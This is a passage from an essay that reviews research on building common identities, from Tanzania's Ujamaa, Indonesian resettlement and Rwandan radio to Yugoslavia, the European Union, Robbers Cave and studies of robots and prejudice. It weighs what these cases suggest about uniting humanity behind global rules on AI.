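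A later study of almost all of mainland Tanzania avoids several of these problems. It concerns Ujamaa, Nyerere's programme of African socialism, whose name roughly means "familyhood". Between 1970 and 1981 the government moved most of the rural population, which came from more than 120 ethnic groups, into planned villages. Most families moved less than eight kilometres, and the moves were compulsory from 1969. In the new villages, children learned in Swahili and took a new subject called Political Education, which taught them to put the nation before the tribe.

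*State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2025) compares people whose exposure to Tanzania's programme differed by district and by age. Officials moved everyone in some districts but only about half the rural population in others, largely because some enforced the policy with more conviction. Only children young enough to start primary school after the programme began received the whole new curriculum. If people who were at school in those years feel more Tanzanian than people born a little earlier, anything that happened to their generation could be the reason. But if the gap between the generations is wider in districts where officials moved more people, something about the programme probably caused the extra difference.

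Carlitz and colleagues used surveys from about two decades after Tanzania's Ujamaa resettlement programme ended to compare districts with different levels of resettlement. Where the share of people moved was one standard deviation higher, or about eight percentage points, people who had been at primary school during Ujamaa identified 0.23 standard deviations more strongly with Tanzania, as opposed to their ethnic group, relative to other generations. The men were also 6.1 percentage points more likely to have married a woman from another ethnic group. The researchers calculate that going from no resettlement to complete resettlement would take someone from feeling more a member of their ethnic group to feeling more Tanzanian, but this is an extrapolation, because even in the least affected district 52 percent of the rural population had been moved.

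Political classes in school seem to have mattered more than moving people into planned villages. The researchers found the effect only among people who had attended primary school, and it was small for those who started after the classes had ended, although they too mixed with children from other groups. An earlier thesis by one of the researchers, Philip Osafo-Kwaako, found that generations who experienced either the planned villages or the political classes, but not both, identified more with their ethnic group than older people did. Moving people together may therefore do little for a common identity, or even harm it, unless someone also teaches them what they have in common.

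Carlitz and colleagues found little effect on trust between ethnic groups. This fits poorly with the argument, described by Lenard and Miller, that a shared identity matters because it makes people trust one another. Ujamaa did increase trust in state media and other government institutions, but the same people were more willing to accept one-party rule and less inclined to demand that their leaders answer to them. One possible explanation for the well-funded schools in Meatu, then, is that people obeyed the local authorities who asked for money, whatever they thought of their neighbours. This is a guess, because the two studies measured different things. Still, anyone who wants people to identify with humanity so that they will support global rules on AI should consider whether that identity would also make them less willing to question whoever makes the rules.

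The programme caused other problems. Collective farming failed badly, which helped end the programme. Opalo (2013), in *Tribe, Nation or Literacy?*, blames Tanzanians' weak English on the emphasis on Swahili, which delayed serious English teaching until high school. Tanzania was also fortunate that resettlement met little violent resistance. Ethiopia's government moved about 12 million people into villages, and Mozambique's moved about 2 million. Both countries suffered long conflicts, though these had many other causes.

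### Why small groups mixed better in Indonesia

Indonesia's leaders faced even greater diversity, with hundreds of languages spread over some 17,000 islands. They chose a national language that was the mother tongue of only about 5 percent of the population, according to Marginal Revolution's *E Pluribus Unum* (2023), and required it in schools. The Javanese, by far the largest group, had to learn it like nearly everyone else. Research on ingroup projection would predict a danger that the Javanese would treat their own speech as the standard for a proper Indonesian, and the choice of language made that harder to do.

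From 1979 to 1988 the government also resettled two million migrants from crowded islands such as Java and Bali in hundreds of new villages elsewhere. The settlers had little say in who their neighbours would be, so some villages ended up with many small ethnic groups and others with two or three large ones. In *Unity in Diversity?*, Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019) used this accidental variation to study how different ethnic mixtures affected people in the long run.

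The economists distinguished two kinds of diversity. Fractionalisation is the chance that two people picked at random come from different groups. Polarisation measures how close a population is to being split into two equal groups. A common way to calculate it is to square each group's share of the population, multiply that by everyone else's share, add up the results for all groups and multiply the total by four, so that the maximum is 1. Three imaginary villages show how the two measures can differ.

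| Village | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50 percent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five groups of 20 percent | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Ten groups of 10 percent | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Bazzi and colleagues measured integration by whether families spoke Indonesian at home, whether people married into other ethnic groups and what they named their children. These are good measures because the government could require children to speak Indonesian in class but had much less control over what families spoke at home. Integration increased in villages with many small groups but declined in those with a few large groups, where people grew more attached to their own. The economists found similar patterns in social capital, public goods and ethnic conflict.

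A person in a village of ten small groups meets few others who speak their language, so they need Indonesian to trade, make friends and find someone to marry. No group is big enough to take over the village council. In a village split between two groups, each group is large enough for its members to live mostly among themselves, and each has one obvious rival. The mix of groups mattered less where they lived in separate parts of the village, which suggests that everyday contact explains why the mix matters.

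The world looks more like the village with many groups by population, but much more like the village with two groups in the race to build frontier AI. India and China, the largest countries, each have less than a fifth of the world's people. Most people in Peru will never live next door to someone from Nigeria, so they will have few of the daily reasons to adapt that the Indonesian settlers had.

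Resettlement also harmed people who may not appear in a study of the new villages. Some of those already living on the receiving islands lost land to the settlers. In 2001 Dayaks in Central Kalimantan killed hundreds of Madurese migrants and drove out many thousands more, although many of the Madurese had come without the government's help.

### Government radio in Rwanda

In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda murdered more than 70 percent of the Tutsi minority. A radio station, RTLM, helped incite the killing. The Rwandan Patriotic Front, a rebel movement led by Tutsis, took the capital that July and has governed the country since. Under Paul Kagame it tried to replace Hutu and Tutsi identities with a Rwandan one. It rewrote textbooks, removed ethnic categories from the census, required people of all groups to work together on monthly community projects and used its own station, Radio Rwanda,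 to spread the message. It demanded a single identity rather than a dual one, and an official said that "we are no longer Hutu, Tutsi or Twa".

Rwanda's mountains block the government radio station's signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, tested 438 people in 52 villages to see whether those within range treated the other ethnic group differently. Since researchers generally can't ask Rwandans their ethnicity, they used eligibility for a genocide survivors' fund as a sign that someone was Tutsi.

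Participants first took a memory test in which they saw drawings of Hutu and Tutsi men, each paired with a neutral statement, and later had to recall which man went with which statement. Someone who often confuses one Hutu with another, but seldom confuses a Hutu with a Tutsi, has sorted the men by ethnicity, perhaps without noticing. People in villages with reception were 10 to 13 percentage points less likely to sort the men this way, though most evidently still did, since the average was 86 percent.

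Next, they chose five partners from a pool of 15 for a face-to-face task. Those within range of the station were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group. They also said they trusted the other group more, by about a quarter of a point on the survey's scale, with no change in trust towards their own group.

The last test was a trust game, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner, who may or may not send any back. In a private version, offers to the other ethnic group were 47 percent higher in villages with radio reception, a difference of 1.13 standard deviations, which is surprisingly large for the effect of a radio station. Blouin and Mukand accounted for distance from transmitters, RTLM coverage during the genocide and other possible explanations, such as economic development. But the study covered only 52 villages, and those without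 reception may also be isolated in ways that are hard to measure.

### Did Rwandans change their identity or only what they said?

Rwandans have strong reasons to hide ethnic feelings. A law against "genocide ideology" is vague enough to cover laughing at someone's misfortune. The ruling party has informants in the villages, and people it suspects of ethnic prejudice can lose access to services or go to prison. The political scientist Susan Thomson, whom Blouin and Mukand quote, describes the apparent reconciliation as "ritualized dissimulation and strategic compliance".

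To test this claim, the economists had some participants play the trust game in public instead. In villages without reception, public offers were over 25 percent higher than private ones, so people there did seem to put on a show of reconciliation when others were watching. In villages with reception, public and private offers were about the same, because private offers were higher than in villages without reception. Blouin and Mukand conclude that the broadcasts had brought private attitudes into line with public behaviour.

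Fear could produce the same pattern if the broadcasts had convinced listeners that no choice is really private, since they might then have been careful in both versions of the game. The memory test makes this less likely, because mistakes of memory are hard to fake. Someone who was only pretending would have no reason to start confusing Hutus with Tutsis.

The memory test, however, measures how readily people sort strangers in drawings by ethnicity, not whether they feel Rwandan. A woman could stop sorting strangers this way and still remember which of her neighbours took part in the killing. On balance, the study suggests that many people within range of the radio changed how they saw and treated the other group, not only what they dared to say. It can't show whether the change would last if the government allowed people to speak freely. The official identity helps protect the peace, but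 it also protects the government, because the ban on discussing ethnicity makes it hard for Hutus to complain that the leadership is mostly Tutsi.

### Football victories and how long they last

African football is a gentler example. *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences* (Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante, 2019) combines the results of 69 official matches with surveys of more than 37,000 people in 25 sub-Saharan countries. It compares people interviewed in the 15 days before a match with people from the same country and language group interviewed in the 15 days after it. The interviews were not scheduled around football, so the two groups should have differed mainly in whether they knew the result.

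After a victory, fewer people said they felt more attached to their ethnic group than to their nation. The researchers first estimated this drop at 37 percent, but *Correction to "Building Nations through Shared Experiences"* (2024) fixed errors in their data and reduced the estimate to 29 percent, or about four percentage points. Trust between ethnic groups was 30 percent higher after a win. The correction also made the difference between winning and not winning less clear, and draws may have had an effect too, though there were only nine of them. Wins against traditional rivals had the largest effect, while wins in friendly matches had no effect. The 2019 paper also reported a stronger effect when the team itself was ethnically diverse, which would suggest that the players served as models of cooperation, but this difference is not statistically significant in the corrected figures.

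The survey effect lasted for at least the 30 days the data covered. To study a longer period, Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly missed out. By the corrected estimate, the countries that qualified had about 8 percent fewer episodes of civil conflict over the next six months. That estimate is only just statistically significant, and the estimate for the last three months alone is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

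A win by the national football team may give politicians a few calmer months to negotiate, at very little cost. Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues don't claim that it creates a nation. Most of the people they surveyed already put their nation first or level with their ethnic group, so the victories may have reminded them of an identity that schools and governments had spent decades building. A win also requires another country to lose, and the researchers cite work by Andrew Bertoli in which international football made conflict between states more likely. If humanity solved a problem together, such as making AI safe, people might feel a similar pride, but it would lack the rivalry that made some of these wins so effective.

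### How banning German backfired

Americans turned against German culture during the First World War, and several states barred the German language from their schools. In *Backlash*, the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka (2016) found that these laws hindered the assimilation they were meant to promote. Compared with German-American children who had escaped the bans, those affected were later less likely to volunteer for the US military in the Second World War, more likely to marry other German Americans and more likely to give their own children distinctly German names. These decisions are more convincing evidence than survey answers because people made them many years later, when nobody was testing their loyalty.

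Parents seem to have made up for what schools stopped teaching. In slides on this research, Fouka (2023) compares church records from 1916 and 1921, which suggest that German-American communities in states with a ban on German in schools put more effort into Sunday schools and services in German. A family that cared about its heritage could respond to a ban by teaching more of it at home and encouraging its neighbours to do the same.

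Laws of this kind did not always provoke a reaction. According to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, a study by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer found that laws making English the only language of instruction had very little effect on immigrant children on average, though they improved English literacy among children in city centres and those whose parents couldn't read or speak English. Most immigrant children were learning English quickly anyway. Fouka also lists successes in nineteenth-century France and in Catalonia, where schools began teaching in Catalan after Franco's dictatorship ended.

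It is not obvious why French schools succeeded by shaming Breton-speaking pupils with a wooden clog, while American bans on teaching German failed. German Americans had their own churches and newspapers, and they could see that the bans targeted them as a suspected enemy. Breton peasants had fewer institutions, and their children needed French to become clerks or teachers. France also kept its policy for generations, whereas the US Supreme Court struck down Nebraska's ban on foreign-language teaching in 1923, four years after the state passed it. Tanzania and Indonesia avoided part of the problem by choosing languages that did not belong to a dominant group.

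### Which of these conditions exist at world scale

The governments that succeeded had four things in common: the power to enforce their policies, schools that reached most children, a common language and decades to work. Since all of the cases took place inside states, they can't prove that a state is necessary. But it is hard to see who else could have moved two million Indonesians or put the same textbooks in every Tanzanian village.

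No world state exists to build a common human identity. The United Nations can't tax people, conscript them or tell them where to live, which may be for the best given how Rwanda and Tanzania used state power. Even Yugoslavia and the European Union, which tried to build identities above the nation, had authorities that could make binding law.

Schools exist almost everywhere, but national governments decide what they teach. In 2023, UNESCO's members agreed on a non-binding recommendation that includes education for global citizenship. In principle, governments could coordinate on a few shared lessons without a world ministry of education. The Tanzanian evidence suggests that what children learn about who they are can still affect them decades later. However, if parents saw these lessons as an attack on their nation or faith, many might do what German Americans did and teach the opposite at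 home.

English is the nearest thing to a world language, but only about 1.5 billion people speak it, fewer than one in five people worldwide. It is also the language of the United States, so it can't be neutral in the way that Swahili and Indonesian were. A shared language may be the least important of the missing conditions, because the Flemish peasants became loyal to France while still speaking Flemish.

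The time needed to build a common identity is harder to replace. Football changed attitudes within days, but the lasting change in Tanzania came from teaching children and waiting for them to grow up. A six-year-old starting a common world curriculum in 2026 would not reach voting age until 2038.

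## Common identities above the nation in Yugoslavia and the European Union

Children following a world curriculum would already belong to nations, each with its own history, heroes and school system. Yugoslavia and the European Union both tried to unite such nations. Yugoslavia ended in wars that killed more than 100,000 people. The European Union has survived, though its citizens are much more attached to their own countries than to the Union.

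### Who called themselves Yugoslavs

Serbs, Croats and Slovenes joined in one kingdom in 1918. In 1929 its Serbian king, Alexander, made himself dictator, renamed the country Yugoslavia and tried to merge its peoples into a single nation. Many Croats saw this as disguised Serbian rule. The communists who took power under Josip Broz Tito at the end of the Second World War abandoned the idea of a single nation, set up a federation of six republics and promoted "brotherhood and unity" among its peoples. The political scientist Aleksandar Pavkovic points out that the socialist state never officially recognised a Yugoslav nation. People could still write "Yugoslav" on the census form, and the percentage who did so changed considerably over time.

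| Census | Whole country | Bosnia and Herzegovina | Croatia | Slovenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1971 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 1981 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| 1991 | about 3 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The 1961 figures are misleading because the government didn't yet recognise Bosnia's Muslims as a nation equal to the Serbs and Croats, so many of them chose "Yugoslav" instead. Most stopped once the government recognised them as a nation. The rise in the number of people calling themselves Yugoslav between 1971 and 1981, to 1.2 million, is better evidence that a common identity was growing, although Tito had died less than a year before the 1981 census and some people may have chosen the label out of loyalty to him. By the spring of 1991, as the country was breaking up, the share of people in Croatia who chose it had fallen by almost three quarters.

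In "Who Were the Yugoslavs?" (1994), the sociologists Duško Sekulić, Garth Massey and Randy Hodson used surveys from 1985 and 1989 to study who called themselves Yugoslavs. City dwellers, young people, Communist Party members and children of mixed marriages were more likely than others to do so. So were people who belonged to a minority in their own republic, such as Serbs in Croatia.

Most of these people had something to gain from the label. The child of a Serb and a Croat didn't have to choose between her parents, and a Serb in Zagreb could feel part of a majority. A Slovene in Slovenia had much less reason to want a wider identity. A human identity might similarly appeal most to migrants, mixed families and people with international careers, who are a small part of the world's population. The demographer Nikolai Botev found that about one marriage in eight in Yugoslavia was mixed in the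 early 1960s, and that the proportion had hardly changed by the late 1980s.

### Three explanations of the collapse

One explanation is that too few people felt Yugoslav. In *Yugoslavia without Yugoslavs*, Jezernik (2023) argues that a true Yugoslav identity never came into being. If he is right, people who want countries to share power over AI should try to build a common attachment first.

The census probably understates attachment to Yugoslavia, because it asked for one nationality and a person who wrote "Croat" could feel Yugoslav as well. Weak Yugoslav identity also doesn't explain where the violence happened. In a survey from 1989 and 1990, which Sekulić, Massey and Hodson also analysed, Bosnians were more tolerant of other nationalities than people in any other republic, yet Bosnia then suffered by far the deadliest of the wars. Slovenia had few declared Yugoslavs and left after ten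 days of fighting. Serbs made up about 31 percent of Bosnia's population and 12 percent of Croatia's, and independence would make them minorities in new states, whereas Slovenia had few Serbs to fight over.

A second explanation lies in the federation's institutions. The constitution of 1974 gave the republics, and two provinces within Serbia, so much power that the federal government could do little without their agreement. Politicians made their careers inside one republic and gained nothing by pleasing voters in another. From 1987, Slobodan Milošević came to dominate Serbia by championing the Serbs of Kosovo, and the alarm this caused elsewhere helped nationalists in Slovenia and Croatia. In 1990 each republic held competitive elections, but the country as a whole never did. The political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan contrast this with Spain after Franco's death, where countrywide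 elections came before regional ones, so the main parties had to look for votes everywhere.

Hayden's *Exititis in Europe?* argues that what failed in Yugoslavia was the idea of a federation of nation-states, each expecting to be sovereign on its own territory. On this view, a common institution needs leaders who depend on support from more than one nation. No world leader is in that position. An American president who gave up a lead in AI, for example, would answer only to American voters.

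The third explanation is economic. Yugoslavia owed foreign lenders about $20 billion by the early 1980s, living standards fell as the government tried to repay them, and prices rose by more than 1,000 percent in 1989. In *Balkan Tragedy* (1995), the political scientist Susan Woodward argues that austerity and the fight over who should bear it destroyed the state's authority. Slovenia, the richest republic, had to pay into a fund for poorer regions such as Kosovo, and its leaders increasingly objected.

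Mexico and Poland also had severe debt crises in the 1980s but did not break up. Yugoslavia's crisis seems to have been so destructive because its politicians could turn every argument about money into an argument between nations. So the economic and institutional explanations account for the breakup much better together than either does alone. Weak common identity may explain why so few people defended the federation once its leaders had turned against it.

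### How European people feel

The European Commission has surveyed public opinion since the 1970s through Eurobarometer. For many years, interviewers asked people whether they saw themselves as their nationality only, their nationality and European, European and their nationality, or European only. In the two decades after 1992, between 51 and 63 percent chose an answer that included "European", according to Eurobarometer's *EU Citizenship*. Between 33 and 46 percent chose their nationality only, and very few chose "European only".

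*National Identity*, a list of survey questions from the German archive GESIS, lists the latest use of this question as November 2018. In the 2018 surveys, about a third of people felt only national, more than half put their nationality first and Europe second, and fewer than one in ten put Europe first. Most people therefore identified with both, but much more strongly with their nation than with Europe.

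In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), 92 percent of EU citizens felt attached to their country, 70 percent to Europe and 62 percent to the European Union. While 52 percent felt "very attached" to their country, only 16 percent felt that way about the Union. The same survey found that three quarters felt they were citizens of the EU, equaling the record set in spring 2025. But only 29 percent said "definitely", and Luxembourg was the only country where more than half did.

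The trend in European identity is more encouraging than its level. EUDENTIFY researchers built a new measure of European identity because most earlier studies relied on the single question about nationality. CORDIS's *Do EU citizens feel less European* reports that European identity grew in most EU countries over 15 years that included the euro crisis and Brexit. This surprised the lead researcher, Theresa Kuhn, who thought such crises might make people want to distance themselves from the Union.

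### Does a democracy need a people first?

In 1995 Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Constitutional Court, argued that Europe shouldn't adopt a constitution. He thought that a constitution has to come from a people who give themselves a government, and that no European people existed. Such a people didn't need common ancestry, in his view, but democracy did require parties, associations and media, as well as a parliament, so that citizens could argue with one another between elections. In Europe nearly all of these were national, largely because people spoke different languages. A stronger European Parliament would therefore look democratic while most voters had no part in the debate behind its decisions.

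Jürgen Habermas replied to Grimm that a European democracy was possible without a people that existed before politics, as Hwang explains in *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?*. *Habermas and the Preservation of European Modernity* describes his view that solidarity, which had grown slowly within nations, could extend beyond their borders. He accepted that Europe lacked a common public debate, civil society and political culture, but he thought common institutions would encourage people to create them. Parties, for example, would have a reason to campaign across borders once they could win something by doing so. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, Habermas (2001) called for a constitution that voters would approve in a referendum.

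EU governments drafted a constitution, but French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. The governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which most countries ratified without a referendum. This seems to support Grimm, although many voters were angry about other things, including their own governments.

Elections to the European Parliament are a better test of what Habermas expected. The Parliament gained power in one treaty after another, yet turnout fell from 62 percent in 1979 to about 43 percent in 2014. Part of the fall came from new member states where few people voted. Turnout then recovered to about 51 percent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024. Giving an institution power doesn't seem to be enough to make people take part in it, but the recovery suggests that the obstacles Grimm described may not be permanent.

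Both men were arguing about wealthy neighbouring democracies that already shared a parliament and a court. The dispute matters for AI because a global body that limited AI development would need people to accept its decisions as legitimate. *A Public no Demos* (Mueller, 2016) offers a less demanding standard, in which people need to share a public debate but need not be a single people. That would still be hard to achieve between the United States and China, because the Chinese government censors much of the debate in China.

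### What a year abroad changes

The Erasmus programme pays for students to spend part of their degree in another European country, partly to make them feel more European. Returning students tend to feel more European than students who stayed at home, but students who already feel European may be more likely to go, as Mitchell (2012) points out.

Researchers need to question the same students before and after the exchange to separate these explanations. Stoeckel (2016) notes in *Contact and Community* that studies comparing people at a single point in time had found an effect, but two well-known studies that followed students over time, by Emmanuel Sigalas and Iain Wilson, had found none. Wilson's students were already more pro-European than their classmates before they left. Theresa Kuhn argued in 2012 that exchange programmes "miss their mark" because university students are already among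 the people who feel most European, and that less educated people would have more room to change.

Two larger studies then found an effect. Mitchell (2015), in *Rethinking the ‘Erasmus Effect’ on European Identity*, followed 1,729 students from 28 universities in six countries and found that those who went on an exchange became more likely to identify as European. In an article for the London School of Economics, Florian Stoeckel described surveying 1,200 German students before they went abroad, when they returned and six months later. They too came back feeling more European, but this depended on friendships with other foreign students, and contact with local people made little difference.

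This makes sense if a German in Seville meets Spaniards as a German but joins Poles and Italians as a fellow foreigner. Living among another people may therefore strengthen a wider identity less than sharing a situation with people from many countries. The students chose to go and were not randomly assigned, so the studies can't rule out that they would have changed anyway.

Even if the effect is real, Erasmus reaches few people. When Stoeckel wrote, about 300,000 students took part each year, or fewer than one in a thousand EU residents. They were also young, educated and mobile, much like the people who had called themselves Yugoslavs.

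### Who paid in the euro crisis

In May 2010, when Greece was close to defaulting on its debts, other eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund lent it €110 billion. The governments did so even though, under an EU treaty clause, no member was liable for another's debts. If solidarity depends on a common identity, they should have helped only as far as their citizens felt close to Greeks.

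The main reason was their shared currency. French and German banks had lent heavily to Greece and other indebted countries, and a collapse in Greece could have spread. The governments later created a permanent rescue fund that could lend €500 billion. In 2012 the head of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Voters in Germany and Finland had not approved that promise, but it calmed the markets almost at once.

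Identity did affect what ordinary people thought of the rescues. The political scientists Michael Bechtel, Jens Hainmueller and Yotam Margalit found in 2014 that Germans' own economic position explained little of their support, while altruism and a cosmopolitan outlook were strongly linked to it. Identity might therefore matter much more when a government has to win a referendum on sharing costs than when leaders can settle the matter among themselves.

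The rescues were loans with harsh conditions, including cuts to wages and pensions, and people in both the lending and borrowing countries resented them. In July 2015, 61 percent of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms. Their government accepted similar terms about a week later because it feared being forced out of the euro. The Greeks accepted losing, but hardly for Miller's reason, which is that citizens expect their fellow citizens to do the same for them. In 2026, 38 percent of Greeks felt attached to the EU, still the lowest share of any member.

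*European citizens and the European Union 1985–2025* (Debomy, 2025) reports that the share of people across the Union who thought their country's membership was a good thing fell from 58 percent in 2007 to 47 percent in 2011, then rose to 62 percent by 2018. Debomy finds that people trust the EU less when they think the economy is doing badly. Complaints about "paying for others" were common in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France, and he dates them to the start of the crisis, before most of the rescues.

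Governments went further during the pandemic, agreeing in July 2020 to borrow €750 billion together and give more than half of it as grants. The hardest-hit countries were among the main beneficiaries. This was easier to defend than help for Greece because no country was to blame for the virus. According to the European Commission, governments have since borrowed together for up to €150 billion in defence loans and, in December 2025, a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. European identity had also grown over these years, so it may have helped. But the 2010 aid came before that growth, and leaders sent it because their countries already depended on one another.

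### Why one union broke and the other held

Neither union had a strong common identity, so that doesn't explain the difference between them. At the peak, about one in twenty people in Yugoslavia called themselves Yugoslav, and fewer than one in ten EU citizens identified first as European in 2018. The EU also has leaders who depend on national voters, and rich members that resent paying for poorer ones.

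Several other differences probably mattered more. EU members are democracies when they join, and they are much richer than Yugoslavia was. They keep their own armies, and few have serious border disputes. They can also leave through a procedure set out in the EU's treaties, whereas Yugoslavia's constitution mentioned a right to secede but gave no way of doing it. Britain used the EU's procedure to leave in 2020, after years of bitter negotiation but no fighting. Debomy estimates that losing this sceptical member raised average approval of the EU by about two points.

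A world agreement on AI couldn't rely on letting countries leave, as the EU did with Britain. Britain's exit mainly hurt trade, but a country that left an agreement limiting AI could build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. The world also has no common currency, no court that can overrule governments on most matters and no membership rules to keep out dictatorships. AI might make countries depend on one another as the euro countries do, if one country's mistake could harm all the others. However, Greek debt was visible in the bond markets every day, and leaders could see what would happen if they did nothing.

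In the European Commission's 2026 survey, 88 percent of EU citizens wanted more rules-based cooperation between the world's countries and regions, though the question didn't mention any downsides. The same survey casts some doubt on the hope that an outside threat quickly brings people together. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of EU citizens with a negative view of the United States rose by 14 points to 73 percent, while attachment to the EU rose by one point.

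## Whether AI as an outsider unites people or divides them

When Europeans' opinion of the United States worsened in 2026, their attachment to the European Union hardly grew. A threat to all of humanity might do more, since no people would be on the other side of it. According to the United Nations record, Ronald Reagan told the General Assembly on 21 September 1987 that he occasionally thought "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish if we were facing an alien threat". People who expect AI to unite humanity hope it will have the effect Reagan imagined.

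Reagan then asked whether an alien force was already among us, by which he meant war. Nuclear war had threatened everyone for decades without making people's differences vanish. In the same speech he complained about the occupation of Afghanistan, where Soviet troops were fighting. The American and Soviet governments had agreed in principle on their missile treaty the week before, but each still blamed the other for the danger of war. They could do so because people start wars, whereas nobody on Earth would be responsible for an alien invasion. AI is more like war than an invasion in this respect, because people build it, and the companies and countries that build it expect to gain from it.

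### What the boys at Robbers Cave did together

In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys, most of them aged 11, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys were white, Protestant and middle-class, and they didn't know each other. The researchers posed as camp staff, split the boys into two groups and kept them apart for about a week, while each group chose a name and developed its own habits. They then brought the Rattlers and the Eagles together for a tournament, with medals and pocket knives for the winners only. Within days the groups were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

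Shared meals and films didn't help, and the boys threw food at each other during the meals. Sherif then gave them problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The staff cut off the camp's water and blamed vandals, so both groups searched the pipeline for the fault. Later they pooled their money to rent a film and used their tug-of-war rope to pull a truck that supposedly wouldn't start. The insults resumed after the early tasks but faded as the boys completed more tasks together. By the end, about 36 percent of the friends that Rattlers named were Eagles, up from 6 percent. The share of Rattlers among the friends that Eagles named rose from about 8 percent to 23 percent.

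Apart from the imaginary vandals, the boys had no common enemy. Sherif had tried one at an earlier camp in 1949, where boys from both groups formed a team to play against outsiders. Hostility between the groups fell for a while, but he thought this just replaced a small conflict with a larger one. Robbers Cave is therefore better evidence that shared work unites people than that a common enemy like Reagan's aliens would. The researchers also designed every task so that both groups were needed and would succeed. The same may not be true of managing AI, and a government that thinks it can do so alone has less reason to join in.

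Later critics doubted that the boys' behaviour was as spontaneous as Sherif claimed. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the researchers were a third group, with power over the other two. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a 1953 camp that Sherif abandoned. The boys there had made friends before he divided them, and they resisted the staff's attempts to turn them against each other. Perry also thinks the staff at Robbers Cave encouraged the hostility they were supposed to be observing. Sherif had no comparison camp where the boys competed but never shared a task, so he couldn't rule out that they would have calmed down anyway.

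The 1953 study of boys suggests that earlier friendship matters. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer similarly found in 1983 that competition between patrols created little hostility among English scouts who already knew each other well.

### When a threat fails to unite

In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser agreed with the German sociologist Georg Simmel that fighting outsiders tends to pull a group together. But he argued that this happens only if the members already think their group is worth preserving and see the danger as a threat to "us". If they think it concerns only some other part of the group, the threat may break the group up. In a 1976 review of the research, the political scientist Arthur Stein added that a threat has to affect the members more or less equally, and that they have to believe they can deal with it together.

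Humanity probably meets the first of Coser's conditions, since nearly everyone would want it to survive. AI less clearly meets the others. An uncontrollable system might endanger people everywhere, but one that replaces call-centre workers harms them while enriching their former employer. People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, so many may see no common danger to unite against.

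### Six studies with robots

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested a milder version of Reagan's idea. They thought that the mere presence of robots might increase panhumanism, a sense of belonging with all other humans, because a Christian and a Muslim have a lot in common compared with a machine. According to the common ingroup identity model, people should then become less prejudiced. They ran six studies with 3,312 participants in total.

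The researchers began with a survey of 181 people. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and about people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, with a correlation of −0.18. A survey can't show that worrying about robots makes anyone more tolerant. Before running their regressions, the researchers subtracted each person's average response from that person's answers, because some people give high ratings to everything. This subtraction can create a negative link by itself, since anyone whose robot rating is above their own average must have other ratings below it.

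For the second study, the researchers wrote two versions of a news article. "Robots: Here to Stay?" described robots taking more and more human jobs, while "Robots: Just a Fad?" described automation as largely a myth. Participants were then asked about four outgroups. Those who had read the first version said they would refuse to live near 0.38 of the groups on average, compared with 0.59 for those who had read the second. They also felt anxious about fewer of the groups. Both differences were about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The difference on a third measure, resentment of immigrants, was not significant. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral article, so the second version might have raised prejudice rather than the first lowering it. They also dropped 75 people who misremembered what they had read, which could have made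 the two groups less comparable.

The third study did not use an article. Participants rated, from 1 to 100, how they would feel if a member of each of the same outgroups were their doctor, their manager, a politician, a military commander or their child's spouse. Some of the 599 participants also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in each role, and they rated the human outgroups 7.71 points higher than the others did. The higher ratings may reflect how people used the scale more than how tolerant they were. Someone who rates both a robot and an immigrant as a child's spouse may give the immigrant a higher score to mark the difference, without feeling any warmer towards immigrants.

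In the fourth study, 729 people imagined that they were the treasurer of a future community. They divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 members, whose photographs and jobs they saw one at a time, and could give each member from $0 to $200. When the community was all human, participants gave Black members an average of $4.67 less than White members. When it also included robots, the gap was $1.29, which could have been chance. Including robots reduced the gap by about $3.40, a statistically significant change. The gap between White and Asian members also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was too uncertain to be strong evidence of an effect.

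This study came closest to measuring behaviour, and it did not tell participants that robots were dangerous. Jackson and colleagues told them that the robots lived and worked beside humans with roughly equal status. But the money was imaginary, so treasurers gave up nothing by dividing it fairly. The gap was also small to begin with, at less than 5 percent of the $100 each member would have received in an equal division.

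The fifth study is the least favourable to the theory. The researchers asked 583 people to write a short essay on one of three topics: the growing robot workforce, a situation that had made them very anxious, or what they had eaten for breakfast. Participants then sorted 12 human groups, such as Muslims, Christians and left-wing extremists, into two boxes, one of which also contained themselves. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in their own box than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced on any of three measures.

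Jackson and colleagues still report an indirect effect on prejudice, which they estimated by combining the essay's effect on panhumanism with the link between panhumanism and lower prejudice. The essay did change how people sorted the groups, but the researchers didn't control who was prejudiced, and tolerant people may simply put more groups in their own box. The indirect effect therefore doesn't show that the essay reduced prejudice overall. The researchers suggest that they found no overall effect because the sorting task absorbed people's attention and weakened the essay's effect, or because of bad luck in sampling.

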